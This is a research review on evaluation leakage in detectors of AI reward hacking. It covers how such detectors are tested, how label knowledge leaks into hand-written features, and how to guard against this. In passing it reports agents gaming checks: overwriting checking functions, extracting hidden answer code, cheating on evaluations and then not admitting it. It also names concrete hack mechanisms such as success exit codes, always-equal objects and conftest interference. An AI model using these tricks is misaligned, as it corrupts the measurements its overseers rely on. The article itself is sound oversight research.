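# Evaluation leakage through hand-engineered features in detectors of reward hacking

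## What a reward-hacking detector is and how it is tested

Reward hacking is getting a high score from an evaluation or reward signal without doing the task its designers wanted to measure. A reward-hacking detector is any rule set, classifier, probe or language model that labels an AI system's behaviour as reward hacking or clean. Developers test detectors on cases that people have already labelled, and publish the score. Evaluation leakage occurs when information about those labels reaches the detector in a way that will not be possible in use, which makes the score too high. Leakage can occur through the people who decide what the detector should look for, and this is harder to spot than a test file accidentally included in the training data.

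Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pools eleven public datasets, includes a version for AI agents. The agent can access two files, one for its solution and one containing the function that checks it. It can work out a valid solution, or it can hack the reward by overwriting the checking function with one that always reports a pass. Both approaches receive the same score. The record of such a run (the agent's messages, reasoning, commands and their outputs) is called a trajectory, and most detectors for language-model agents take some part of it as input.

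Detectors matter because undetected hacks corrupt measurements that people rely on. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated on the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard method, which counts every detected cheating attempt as a failure, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Because the treatment of flagged runs can change the estimate by a factor of more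 than twenty, its accuracy depends on how accurately runs are flagged.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. When asked, the models less than half the time both named what they had done and called it wrong, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). For now, the institute relies on manual review and a language model that monitors the runs.

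### Kinds of detector

The simplest detector uses a rule or text pattern to flag any run whose trajectory contains a given string or event. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems in a workspace where cheating was easy, and flagged any run in which the agent edited or deleted the test files. This rule is easy to run and understand, but it also flagged runs by Google's Gemini, which in six cases deleted the test script although its solution was correct. *EvilGenie* attributes these deletions to training that taught the model to clean up after itself, and classifies them as other misaligned behaviour. A person had to make that classification because the file log alone could not determine it.

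A hand-engineered feature is a measurable property of a trajectory that a person has defined, such as whether it edits a test file or how often a text pattern occurs. A classifier combines several features to judge whether the trajectory contains reward hacking. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied agents that play games and control simulated robots. One of their detectors reduces the rewards in an episode to ten numbers, including the mean, the variance, the trend, the largest jump and the count of changes bigger than three standard deviations. It then flags unusual episodes with an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores each data point by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on episodes labelled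 by experts. It also used features from their own framework. In both designs, the algorithm determines how the features are used, but it cannot use a property that nobody thought to measure.

Trained text encoders don't need a list of features. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small neural network of about 14 million parameters to turn a whole trajectory into 128 numbers. Training moves the numbers for two trajectories closer together if the trajectories agree on three yes-or-no facts: whether the environment gave a reward, whether the agent hacked, and whether its prompt had told it to. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then converts the 128 numbers into a probability of hacking. The attraction is the low cost per verdict, which Belenky and colleagues estimate, but have not measured, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of having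 a large language model read the same trajectory.

A probe uses a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it produces each piece of text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on reward-hacking examples and another on ordinary instructions. They recorded and compressed the activations of both, then fitted a linear classifier at each monitored layer to tell the two copies apart. For a new response, the probe averages the classifiers' probabilities over the tokens (word fragments) and then over the layers, and flags the response if the result reaches 0.5. Because the classifiers learned to tell the copies apart, which may not be the same as detecting hacks, Wilhelm and colleagues also checked the probe against verdicts from another model, GPT-4o.

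An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read a trajectory and rate how likely it is to be a hack. Quan and colleagues gave six models the same prompt and asked each for its reasoning and a probability from 0 to 100, with 50 as the cut-off. The judge in *EvilGenie* is given only the problem and the agent's final solution file, and classifies the solution as a hack, a legitimate attempt or a "heuristic" (one that works on many of the tests without solving the problem in general).

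Human choices shape all of these detectors. With rules and features, the choices are explicit, and a reader can check them line by line. With encoders and probes, they are in the training examples. With an LLM judge, they are in the rubric, where a phrase about "modifying the tests" can have the same effect as a hand-written feature even though it looks like plain English.

### Where the test cases and labels come from

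A test needs trajectories and, for each one, a label: the verdict, hack or clean, against which the tester scores the detector's output.

Some testers write the test cases themselves. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks and ran 120 of them per model under each of four security settings. Other testers have a model write the cases. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a catalogue of 54 kinds of hack and had it write realistic coding sessions, some with a hack and some deliberately without. After three software engineers reviewed the sessions, 517 remained, 249 of them benign.

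A model can also be told, prompted or trained to hack a real task, and a hack produced this way is called an elicited example. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to each task telling the agent to look for ways past the automatic checks, and collected 3,632 hacks. Their 2,352 clean trajectories come from successful runs without the instruction.

A natural example is a hack that a model committed without being asked to. Natural examples most resemble the hacks a detector will be used to find, but they accumulate slowly. Gabor and colleagues counted 12 hacks among 308 submissions from two coding agents. This is probably why prompted examples are more common. In Quan and colleagues' inventory of eleven datasets, six consist of prompted examples, three of natural ones, and two contain both.

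Labels come from equally mixed sources. For Countdown, Quan and colleagues label a trajectory a hack exactly when the expression `sorted(used_numbers)` is missing from the rewritten test file. This rule is consistent, but an agent that kept the expression and disabled the check in some other way would be labelled honest. Bercovich and colleagues had an LLM judge classify their trajectories and spot-checked the results by hand. A detector tested on such labels is scored on its agreement with the judge, which can be wrong. Human review is the usual remedy, though it rarely covers the whole dataset. Gabor and colleagues examined 27 suspicious problems, most of them flagged by an automatic method. They spot-checked the solutions the judge had called legitimate and assumed the rest were clean. Of the eleven datasets in the inventory, only two rest on human review alone, and one has no verification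 on record.

### Splits and scores

Builders normally divide their labelled trajectories into a training set for the classifier and a test set held back for the final score. Several of the datasets in *RH-Detect* contain both a hack and a clean answer to the same prompt, so a purely random split can put the same prompt in both sets. To prevent this, Quan and colleagues keep rows that share a prompt together, and Belenky and colleagues let no task appear in more than one part of the split.

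Four counts describe a detector's performance at a given threshold: hacks flagged, hacks missed, clean runs flagged and clean runs passed. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are hacks. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of hacks that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean runs that the detector flags. The invented counts below are for a detector with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5% on two sets of 1,000 trajectories, and for a baseline that never flags anything.

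| | Detector, hacks rare | Never flags, hacks rare | Detector, half are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged | 16 | 0 | 400 |
| Hacks missed | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean runs flagged | 49 | 0 | 25 |
| Clean runs passed | 931 | 980 | 475 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 24.6% | undefined | 94.1% |
| Recall | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.86 |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, ranks the useless detector first. If 20 of 1,000 runs are hacks, a detector that flags nothing is right 98% of the time. On the 308 submissions in *EvilGenie*, the same detector would score 96%.

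Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common hacks are. It fell from 94% to 25% with the same detector because 980 clean runs produce more false alarms than 500 do. If π is the share of hacks among all runs, precision equals π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), so a precision figure means little without π. In the six datasets that Quan and colleagues used to test their judges, hacks make up between 46% and 52% of the cases. Real rates vary widely. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for one current model to 62.8% for another.

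Researchers therefore often report measures that do not depend on the mix of hacks and clean cases. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random hack a higher score than a random clean case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three hacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean runs score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The hack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. AUROC summarises the ranking at every threshold, including those that nobody would use because they would produce too many false alarms for reviewers to handle. TPR at 5% FPR measures performance at one practical threshold. It is the share of hacks caught when the detector flags 5% of clean cases. The same change can affect the two measures by rather different amounts. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agents' commentary from the trajectories, their judge's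 AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.92, while its TPR at 5% FPR fell from 0.82 to 0.44.

### What counts as evaluation leakage

All of these measures compare outputs with labels, and none shows how the detector arrived at its outputs. A high AUROC may mean that the detector picks up hacking, or that it could infer the labels from something else in the test.

The most important part of the definition is the qualification "by a route that will not exist in use". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates it. The experimenters had planted biases in a reward signal, so they had information that no ordinary user of a detector would have: an unbiased score for each output, the size of the planted bonus and the reference labels. To prevent evaluation leakage, they removed all of this from the copy of the data given to their detector, a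 language-model agent that investigates training runs. They kept the prompt, the output, the visible score and the grading rubric, since a real investigator would have those too.

"Leakage" is also the name of a reward hack. Atinafu and Cohen use "train/test leakage" for an agent that reads held-out data or test labels while it is supposed to be training a model. This cheating inflates the agent's own score. Evaluation leakage inflates the detector's score instead, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Both can occur in one experiment, for example, when an agent reads the test answers and a detector catches it only because the detector's author knew beforehand which file the agent would open.

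Using general knowledge of hacking is not leakage, because that knowledge will be just as available for future runs that nobody has labelled. For example, an author might write the feature "edits a test file" because agents are known to do that. Leakage occurs when an author reads the hacks in the test set, notices that most of them touch a file with a particular name, and writes a feature for that name. The training and test files may still be separate on disk, and an audit for duplicate rows would find nothing.

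## How knowledge of the labels gets into features and test cases

Most authors would notice if they copied a file name from the test set's hacks into a feature, but knowledge of the labels can also reach a detector in four less visible ways. The author may try many features and keep the ones that separate the test cases, use a feature that repeats the rule behind the labels, write test cases with the features already in mind, or collect hacks and clean runs by different methods. Few published studies isolate any of these in hand-written features for reward hacking, so the argument here relies mostly on arithmetic, on how researchers built the existing datasets, and on evidence from other fields where the problem appeared earlier.

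### Trying many features and keeping the ones that work

Suppose an author has 20 hacks and 20 clean runs, and thinks of 200 yes/no features that might tell them apart, such as whether the agent lists the directory twice or whether its last message contains the word "successfully". Suppose all 200 are useless, so whether a feature matches the label on any given case is a coin flip. On average, a feature will match the labels on 20 of the 40 cases, but it has about a 1.9% chance of matching at least 27. An author who finds a feature that is mostly wrong will reverse it, which doubles the chance to about 3.8%. So on average, about 7.7 of the 200 features will match the labels on at least 27 cases by luck, either as written or reversed.

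The author keeps five of these, drops the other 195, and flags a run when at least three of the five point to a hack. If each is right on 27 of the 40 cases (67.5%) and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.675⁵ + 5 × 0.675⁴ × 0.325 + 10 × 0.675³ × 0.325², or about 0.80, so the detector gets roughly 32 of the 40 cases right. On fresh runs each feature is still no better than a coin flip, so the detector is right half the time. Checking ideas against the data and keeping those that score well is ordinary feature engineering, so this can happen without anyone cheating.

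*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) sets up much the same situation for AI agents. In one of its three tasks, the features are random noise and each label is an independent coin flip, so no honest method can reliably beat 50% accuracy. An agent can still raise its score on the public test set by fitting its predictions to those particular labels, but the gain disappears on a held-out set whose labels came from other coin flips. Submitting such a solution is a reward hack. Choosing detector features by how well they fit the test labels inflates the score for the same reason, but people who do this usually report the score as a result in their paper.

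Geneticists learned about this leakage from data with thousands of genes per patient. According to *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, an article on choosing genes for medical classifiers, the bias is most severe when researchers select genes using the entire dataset, including the validation cases, and then cross-validate (train on one part of the data, test on the rest, and rotate). *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* mentions an experiment in which this procedure produced perfect classification of completely fake data.

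There is a limit to how much luck can contribute. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a general bound on the error that comes from choosing what to report after seeing the data. In the case that matters here, it works in three steps. The match between a feature and a label is a yes/no outcome, and such an outcome varies about its mean no more widely, in a precise sense, than a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1/2. Averaging over n independent cases brings this down to 1/(2√n). The best of k such averages exceeds its true value, in expectation, by at most that figure times √(2 ln k). Multiplying out, the best of k useless features on n cases has an expected excess over chance of at most

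√(ln k / 2n).

In the example, k is 400 because the author can use each of the 200 features in either direction. The bound is then √(5.99 / 80), or about 27 percentage points. If the features are independent, the best one will agree with the labels on about 29 of the 40 cases on average, which is 23 points above chance and close to the bound.

k is hard to determine from a published list of features, because it counts every feature the author considered and the list contains only those the author kept. Russo and Zou also count analyses that would have been chosen only if the data had been different. In their example, two analysts have the same data on 2,000 genes and on patients' weights at three points in time. Alice decides beforehand which weight change to study. Bob looks at some averages, picks the interval that seems most interesting, discards half the genes and computes 1,000 correlations.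 His k is still 6,000, because with other data he could have ended up with any of the 2,000 genes and any of the three intervals. An author who reads a test set and writes only five features may have a large k for the same reason.

Knowledge of the labels may also come from other people's evaluations. *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, a post on overfitting to test sets, points out that researchers who avoid training on the test set still borrow design choices from published work, and that the published models are presumably the best of many. Reward-hacking research has few public datasets, so a borrowed feature has quite possibly already been tested on the same cases the borrower will use.

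Combining features increases the excess. The vote of five had an excess of 30 points, more than the 27 that the bound allows for a single feature, because the author was choosing a set of five. If each feature can point either way, there are about 81 billion such sets. With k set to that number, the bound is 56 points, which rules nothing out because a detector can be at most 50 points better than chance.

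*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, gives a bound that helps estimate how many test cases an author would need. If k classifiers are fixed before anyone sees the data and are then tested on n cases, the probability that any of them has a measured error more than ε away from its true error is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). For one detector, about 740 cases are enough to be 95% sure that the measured error is within five percentage points of the true error. For 200 features, it takes about 1,800. The bound no longer holds once the author uses earlier scores to choose the next feature. On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap between measured and true error can then grow with the square root of k, instead of the square root of k's logarithm as for features fixed in advance. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) demonstrated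 this with shuffled labels. Adding features step by step according to the leaderboard score produced ten features, all related to the labels only by chance, and a model that strongly overfitted the leaderboard's data.

Those are worst cases, and the effect is often much smaller when people search in good faith. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings with final rankings on unused data in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. It is unclear whether this finding applies to hand-written features, because Kaggle contestants see only their scores and never the test labels, while someone writing a feature may have read every labelled trajectory and may have only a dozen hacks to read.

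### Features that repeat the labelling rule

The labels for the Countdown cases in *RH-Detect* depend on a single expression, `sorted(used_numbers)`. A detector with a feature for that expression would get a perfect score on these cases but would miss every hack that the labelling rule misses.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a more careful rule, but the same difficulty would arise if someone tested a detector on its labels. The paper counts a program as a confirmed hack if it passes the default tests, fails a stricter version of them, and is found by an automated code scan to contain one of three known mechanisms. These are ending the test process with an exit code that signals success, returning an object that the language treats as equal to everything, and using a configuration file called `conftest` to interfere with the test runner.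 The rule suits the paper's purpose of counting known kinds of hacks without mistaking a legitimate program for one.

Suppose that 60 of 100 real hacks use one of the three mechanisms and 40 use something else. The rule confirms the 60, and a careless tester treats the other 40 as clean. A detector whose features are the three mechanisms catches all 60, so its measured recall is 100%, although its true recall is 60%. A better detector that also caught the other 40 would score worse on this test, because those 40 would be counted as false alarms.

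The overlap between feature and label can also be partial. In *BAITBENCH*, two LLM judges decide whether an agent hacked, and their evidence includes the agent's recomputed score on held-out data. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the median drop from the public to the held-out score was 0.25 for the runs labelled as hacks and 0.005 for the rest. Because the judges had seen the drop before they gave their verdicts, Prasad and colleagues call the comparison a coherence check and not independent validation. The same limitation would apply to a detector that used the size of the drop as a feature and was tested on these labels.

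Human review does not always make labels independent of automatic detection methods. In *EvilGenie*, automatic methods had selected most of the problems that Gabor and colleagues examined by hand. A hack that every method missed would probably have kept its clean label, and a new detector with similar features would be scored as correct for missing it too.

### Test cases written to match the features

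Suppose an author believes that agents hack by editing the test file. The author writes a feature that detects such edits, then writes 50 hacks and 50 honest runs to test it. Because of that belief, the agent edits the test file in 45 of the hacks. It never does so in the honest runs, because an honest agent would have no reason to. The feature catches 90% of the hacks with no false alarms, so its accuracy is 95%.

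Suppose that in real use only 30% of hacks involve the test file, and that 5% of honest agents touch it while tidying up, as Gemini did in *EvilGenie*. Accuracy on an even mix of hacks and clean runs then falls to 62.5%, which suggests that the 95% mostly measured how consistently one person imagines reward hacking.

It matters little whether the feature or the test case is written first, or whether the same person writes both. A language model that writes hacks from a catalogue, as Claude did for Deshpande and colleagues, will produce the kinds listed there. If whoever designs the detector works from the same catalogue, the test cases will fit the features as well as if one person had written both.

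Knowledge of the labels can shape a detector's tools even when the labels are hidden from the detector itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* kept the labels from its detector and tested it on six training runs with planted biases towards self-praise or towards particular wording, tone or formatting. But one group of the detector's tools checks how the score correlates with particular tokens, along with other measures of bias, and the paper describes these tools as covering the signatures of known shortcuts. The same team chose both the shortcuts and the tools for finding them. Another group of tools lets the detector write and run its own analyses, so it doesn't depend entirely on the ready-made checks. This design can't show how much the match between tools and shortcuts helped the detector. Measuring that would require a test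 with shortcuts chosen by people outside the team.

### Hacks and clean runs from different sources

In *Terminal Wrench*, only the agents that produced the hacks were told to look for ways past the automatic checks, so the hacks and the clean runs can differ in more than hacking. An agent given this instruction may mention it in its reasoning, word its plans differently or spend longer reading the checking script. A feature that counts mentions of the checker might therefore separate the two sets very well but be of little use against an agent that hacks without being told to and doesn't discuss it.

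A dataset artefact is a difference between the hacks and the clean runs that comes from how people made the examples, not from the hacking. It can be unrelated to the agent's behaviour, such as a difference in folder names, file formats, prompt length or agent software version. Someone can write a feature that relies on an artefact without knowing about it, because they only need to notice that the feature works.

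*Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), a study of software that hijacks other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, describes a simple check on single features. For each value of a feature, the check predicts the most common label among the cases with that value. The check then rescales the share of correct predictions, L, as (L − p) / (1 − p), where p is the share of cases in the larger class. A score of 0 means that the feature predicts no better than always guessing the larger class, and 1 means that it determines the label. For example, if 80 of 100 hacks and none of 100 clean runs took place in a folder called `run_b`, predicting the label from whether a run took place there gets 80 + 100 of the 200 cases right, so L is 0.9 and the rescaled score is 0.8.

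A score of 0.8 is alarming for a folder name but might be legitimate for "overwrites the checking function", and the formula does not distinguish between the two cases. It also gives a perfect 1 to anything unique to each run, such as a serial number, because every lookup then contains a single case. Someone still has to judge whether the feature should predict the label. Partial-input baselines apply the same idea to larger parts of a trajectory by giving a classifier only material that should not be enough to decide the label.

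Pooling datasets can also let knowledge of the labels into a feature. Suppose source A contributes 90 hacks and 10 clean runs, while source B contributes 10 hacks and 90 clean runs. A feature that only recognises source A has an AUROC of 0.90 on the pool and exactly 0.5 within each source. Such a feature would gain little in *RH-Detect*, where hacks make up about half of each dataset on which Quan and colleagues tested their judges. But they warn that a detector can still raise its pooled AUROC by separating the easier hacks of one source from the easier clean cases of another. Someone monitoring a single system would never need to make that comparison.

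### Why a random split does not help

A random split into training and test sets can prevent leakage only if it is made before anyone has looked at the cases, and in all four situations the leakage happens before the split.

The author chose the five lucky features by looking at all 40 cases. If the author now sets aside 10 of those cases at random and fits a classifier to the other 30, the five features still agree with the labels on about 67.5% of the 10, and their majority vote still gets about 80% of them right. Although the classifier was not fitted to the 10 test cases, the author had already used them to choose the features.

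If the Countdown cases are split at random, the same rule labels both the training set and the test set. Splitting hacks that one author invented puts that author's hacks in both sets. If an added instruction produced all the hacks, both sets contain traces of it, and the detector will score better by learning them. Quan and colleagues keep cases with the same prompt in the same set, which addresses a different problem and doesn't fix any of these.

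A simple cure for feature searches is to lock away part of the data before anyone starts thinking about features. Russo and Zou's bound then falls to zero, because the choice of features cannot depend on chance patterns in data that the author hasn't seen. No split of the same collection is enough for the other three. The tester needs labels from another rule, or cases from other people, or hacks and clean runs from the same process.

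### Errors that shrink with more data and errors that do not

The luck in a feature search is a selection error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The other three are biases that depend on the kind of cases in the collection, so adding more cases of the same kind does not reduce them. The table compares the bound for the 200 useless features with the invented example of the author who expected every hack to touch the test file. In that example, measured accuracy was 95% and accuracy in use was 62.5%.

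| Test cases | Most that the best of 200 useless features can gain through selection, on average | Overstatement from test cases written to match the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 points | 32.5 points |
| 400 | 8.7 points | 32.5 points |
| 4,000 | 2.7 points | 32.5 points |

A larger collection of cases can make a biased accuracy figure more convincing, because the standard error shrinks while the bias remains. At an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points with 40 cases and 0.3 with 4,000.

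Collecting more data in the same way makes a feature search less likely to pick up chance differences between the hacks and the clean runs, but better at finding artefacts of how the cases were produced. A search through hundreds of useless features on 40 cases mostly finds chance differences. With 4,000 cases, chance has largely averaged out, and the search finds real differences between the two groups. If different procedures produced the hacks and the clean runs, those real differences include the artefacts. The artefacts may well be the most consistent differences in the data, since the output of a script or a prompt template varies less than agents' hacks do.

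Correcting for the number of attempts does not correct for leakage, as a study of automated stock trading shows. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had language models search for trading strategies, recorded every strategy they tried, and raised the threshold for success to account for the number of attempts. He also planted a strategy that could see future prices. Its Sharpe ratio, the return relative to its variability, was an implausibly high 35, yet it passed every statistical test for overfitting. Those tests check whether luck could explain a score, and this score came from seeing future prices.

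Reporting that 200 features were tried, and adjusting a detector's score accordingly, corrects only for selection error. A feature that repeats the labelling rule would survive any such adjustment, as the planted strategy did.

### Leakage in other fields

Data miners described the general problem well before anyone built detectors for language-model agents. *Leakage in Data Mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The journal version (2012) makes the definition depend on the goal of the modelling, so the same information can be legitimate in one project and a leak in another. The paper recommends a learn-predict separation, which keeps the information used to build a model apart from the cases on which it must make predictions. It also suggests ways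 to detect leakage when the modeller had no control over how the data came about, as is the case for anyone who downloads a ready-made collection of reward hacks.

A decade later the problem was still widespread. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers. (An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), counted 20 reviews and 329 papers, and both sets of figures are in circulation.) They consider their count a lower bound because most of the reviews examined only the text of the papers, not the code or data. Computer security is probably the field on their list closest to reward-hacking detection, and the review they cite for it found some kind of pitfall in all 30 papers it covered.

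They also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars. In every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, the advantage came from leakage. In the 2022 version they add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. Reading a paper probably won't reveal leakage through hand-written features either, because researchers will list the features in the methods section but will rarely mention whether they thought of them before or after reading the test cases.

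Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight types, and the four ways in which labels reach a detector fall under three of them. Searching for features on the test cases is what they call feature selection on the training and test set, although they mostly have software in mind and here a person does the selecting. A feature that repeats the labelling rule is an illegitimate feature, specifically a proxy for the outcome. Their example is a model that predicts high blood pressure partly from whether the patient takes drugs for it.

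Writing test cases around the features is a form of sampling bias, because the test set then does not represent the cases that the claim is about. A study of autism prediction had a similar fault because it left out borderline patients, who are the hardest to diagnose. Taking hacks and clean runs from different sources is partly sampling bias and partly the use of illegitimate features. When the monitor is in use, hacks and honest runs will both come from ordinary work, so a feature that tells the two sources apart will not tell hacks from honest runs. Earlier authors had not treated sampling bias as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other leakage, it involves a spurious correlation between features and outcome and leads to an estimate of performance that is too high.

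They contrast scientific research with modelling competitions, where an impartial third party holds the test set and contestants can't see it. In most research, the person who builds the model has the whole dataset from the start. They say this often causes leakage. People who build reward-hacking detectors usually have the whole dataset from the start too.

### The objection from expert knowledge

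People who build detectors for practical use will object that features are supposed to contain expert knowledge. An author who ignored what is known about reward hacking would write worse features, and this would not make the detector's results more trustworthy.

*Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), a list compiled by the data-science fellowship DSSG, calls the boundary between domain knowledge and leakage a grey area. Model builders want to use everything they know about the domain, but some of that knowledge may not carry over to the future, and the model then performs worse than expected after deployment.

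The objection is right about the features, but it confuses general knowledge of how agents hack with knowledge of the test labels. Knowing that agents overwrite checking functions will help with future runs, but knowing that case 17 in the test set is a hack will not.

Two authors could arrive at the same feature, "overwrites the checking function", in different ways. One takes it from published incident reports before the test set exists. The other writes it after reading the test set and noticing that many of the hacks do this. The code is identical, so the two detectors will perform identically in use. The first author's score is a fair estimate of how the feature does on cases like those in the test, but the second author's is probably too high, because a different sample of hacks would have led that author to write a different feature. Leakage is a fault in the test, so inspecting the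 detector will not reveal it, and showing that a feature is good does not rule it out. Blinding authors to the test cases, or limiting what they can learn from them with a reusable holdout, removes the need to guess how they arrived at a feature.

In practice, feature authors tend to be somewhere in between. Someone may know from experience that test-file edits matter, and then learn from the test cases that the pattern should cover deletions, ignore temporary files and apply only after the first failed test. The idea came from expertise, but the refinements may have come from the labels. In Russo and Zou's framework, the bias is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly the choice responds to chance patterns in the data. Bob's look at some overall averages should bias his result less than his picking the single best gene at the end. By the same reasoning, skimming a few trajectories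 to learn the file format is fairly harmless, unlike adjusting a pattern until it catches the last three missed hacks.

A detector that fits the hacks in the test set will do well in practice if most future hacks resemble them. They may, but the test score is not evidence that they will. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks that work in known ways and 10% of hacks that work in new ones. If 80% of future hacks are of known kinds, it will catch 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, of future hacks. If the share is 40%, it will catch 42%. A test made up of known exploits measures only the 90% catch rate, not the catch rate on new kinds of hacks or the share of future hacks that are of known kinds.

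A high score can be good evidence that a detector recognises known exploits, provided that the author did not use the test cases to choose the features, that the labels do not simply repeat the features, and that the hacks and clean runs do not differ in any other way that a feature could pick up. This evidence is useful for many purposes because old exploits do return, but it is weak evidence about exploits that nobody has thought of yet. Those exploits will probably make up a growing share of the remaining hacks as developers close off the ones they know about.

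## Detectors tested by the people who wrote their rules

How much a detector's score can be trusted depends on who chose the features, produced the test cases and set the labels, and in what order. To measure the leak directly, researchers would need to have one group write features without seeing the test cases and another write them after reading the cases, then compare the two sets of features on fresh runs. No published study of reward hacking appears to have done this. But the published detectors are described in enough detail to show where knowledge of the labels could have leaked in, and sometimes to estimate how much it could have affected the scores.

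### Features that need the true reward

Shihab and colleagues took six categories of reward hacking from earlier work and wrote one detector for each. They distinguish the proxy reward, which the agent is trained on, from the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted, such as finishing the game. Together the six detectors reached an F1 of 0.800. The last column of the table gives the F1 of the other five detectors when one is left out.

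| Detector | What triggers it | Needs the true reward | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The ratio of proxy to true reward departs from its usual value | Yes | 0.758 |
| Proxy optimisation | The correlation between proxy and true reward falls by more than 0.5 | Yes | 0.759 |
| Objective misalignment | The agent's sequences of three actions are unusual | No | 0.787 |
| Exploitation patterns | The score lies far outside its normal range | No | 0.789 |
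| Reward tampering | Statistics of the rewards are unusual | No | 0.792 |
| Wireheading | Checksums or system calls reveal interference with the reward code | No | 0.796 |

The reward-tampering detector is the isolation forest that uses ten numbers per episode, eight of which the paper names. It flags any episode whose anomaly score is above the 90th percentile of the training data, so it flags about a tenth of the training episodes whether or not any involve tampering.

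Three reinforcement learning experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On these episodes, the detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. Expert labels for another 13,091 episodes would have cost too much, so Shihab and colleagues counted each of those episodes as a hack if at least three of their own six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, and they report no precision or recall for those episodes.

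That deals with the obvious leak, but two of the detectors take the true reward as an input. The paper defines reward hacking as scoring highly without meeting the intended objective, so comparing the proxy reward with the true reward comes close to applying the definition. The paper does not report whether the experts could see the true reward, or the detectors' outputs, while labelling. If they judged episodes by the gap between the two rewards, the labels and the two features came from the same comparison.

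The two detectors also matter most to the result. Their categories contain 71% of the labelled hacks, and removing either one lowers F1 by about four points, compared with at most 1.3 points for any other detector. No reported test removes both detectors, so it's unclear how well the system would work for someone who has only the proxy reward.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on the intended use. A shopping site can measure both clicks and purchases, so comparing them is a good feature there. But people mostly want a detector because the true measure is missing or impractical to collect on every run, and the 78.4% and 81.7% figures are for a detector that these people cannot run. Shihab and colleagues list the need for a well-defined true objective among their limitations.

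Threshold tuning is a smaller worry. The researchers chose the thresholds to maximise F1 in cross-validation on the same 2,156 episodes, and later reported that F1 stayed above 0.75 for all 243 combinations of settings they tried. Under Russo and Zou's bound, choosing the best of 243 fixed options on 2,156 cases inflates accuracy by at most about 3.6 points on average.

### The same figures for a different method

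The paper's later version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026), introduces a stress test that changes something that should not affect an honest agent, such as a physics setting in a simulator. If the high reward disappears, the agent was probably exploiting a quirk of the simulator.

This version reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes as the stress test's results. These figures and the scores for each category are unchanged from the earlier version, and an appendix describes the same six detectors, none of which perturbs anything. Unless the stress test operated inside those detectors, the figures still measure the hand-written rules.

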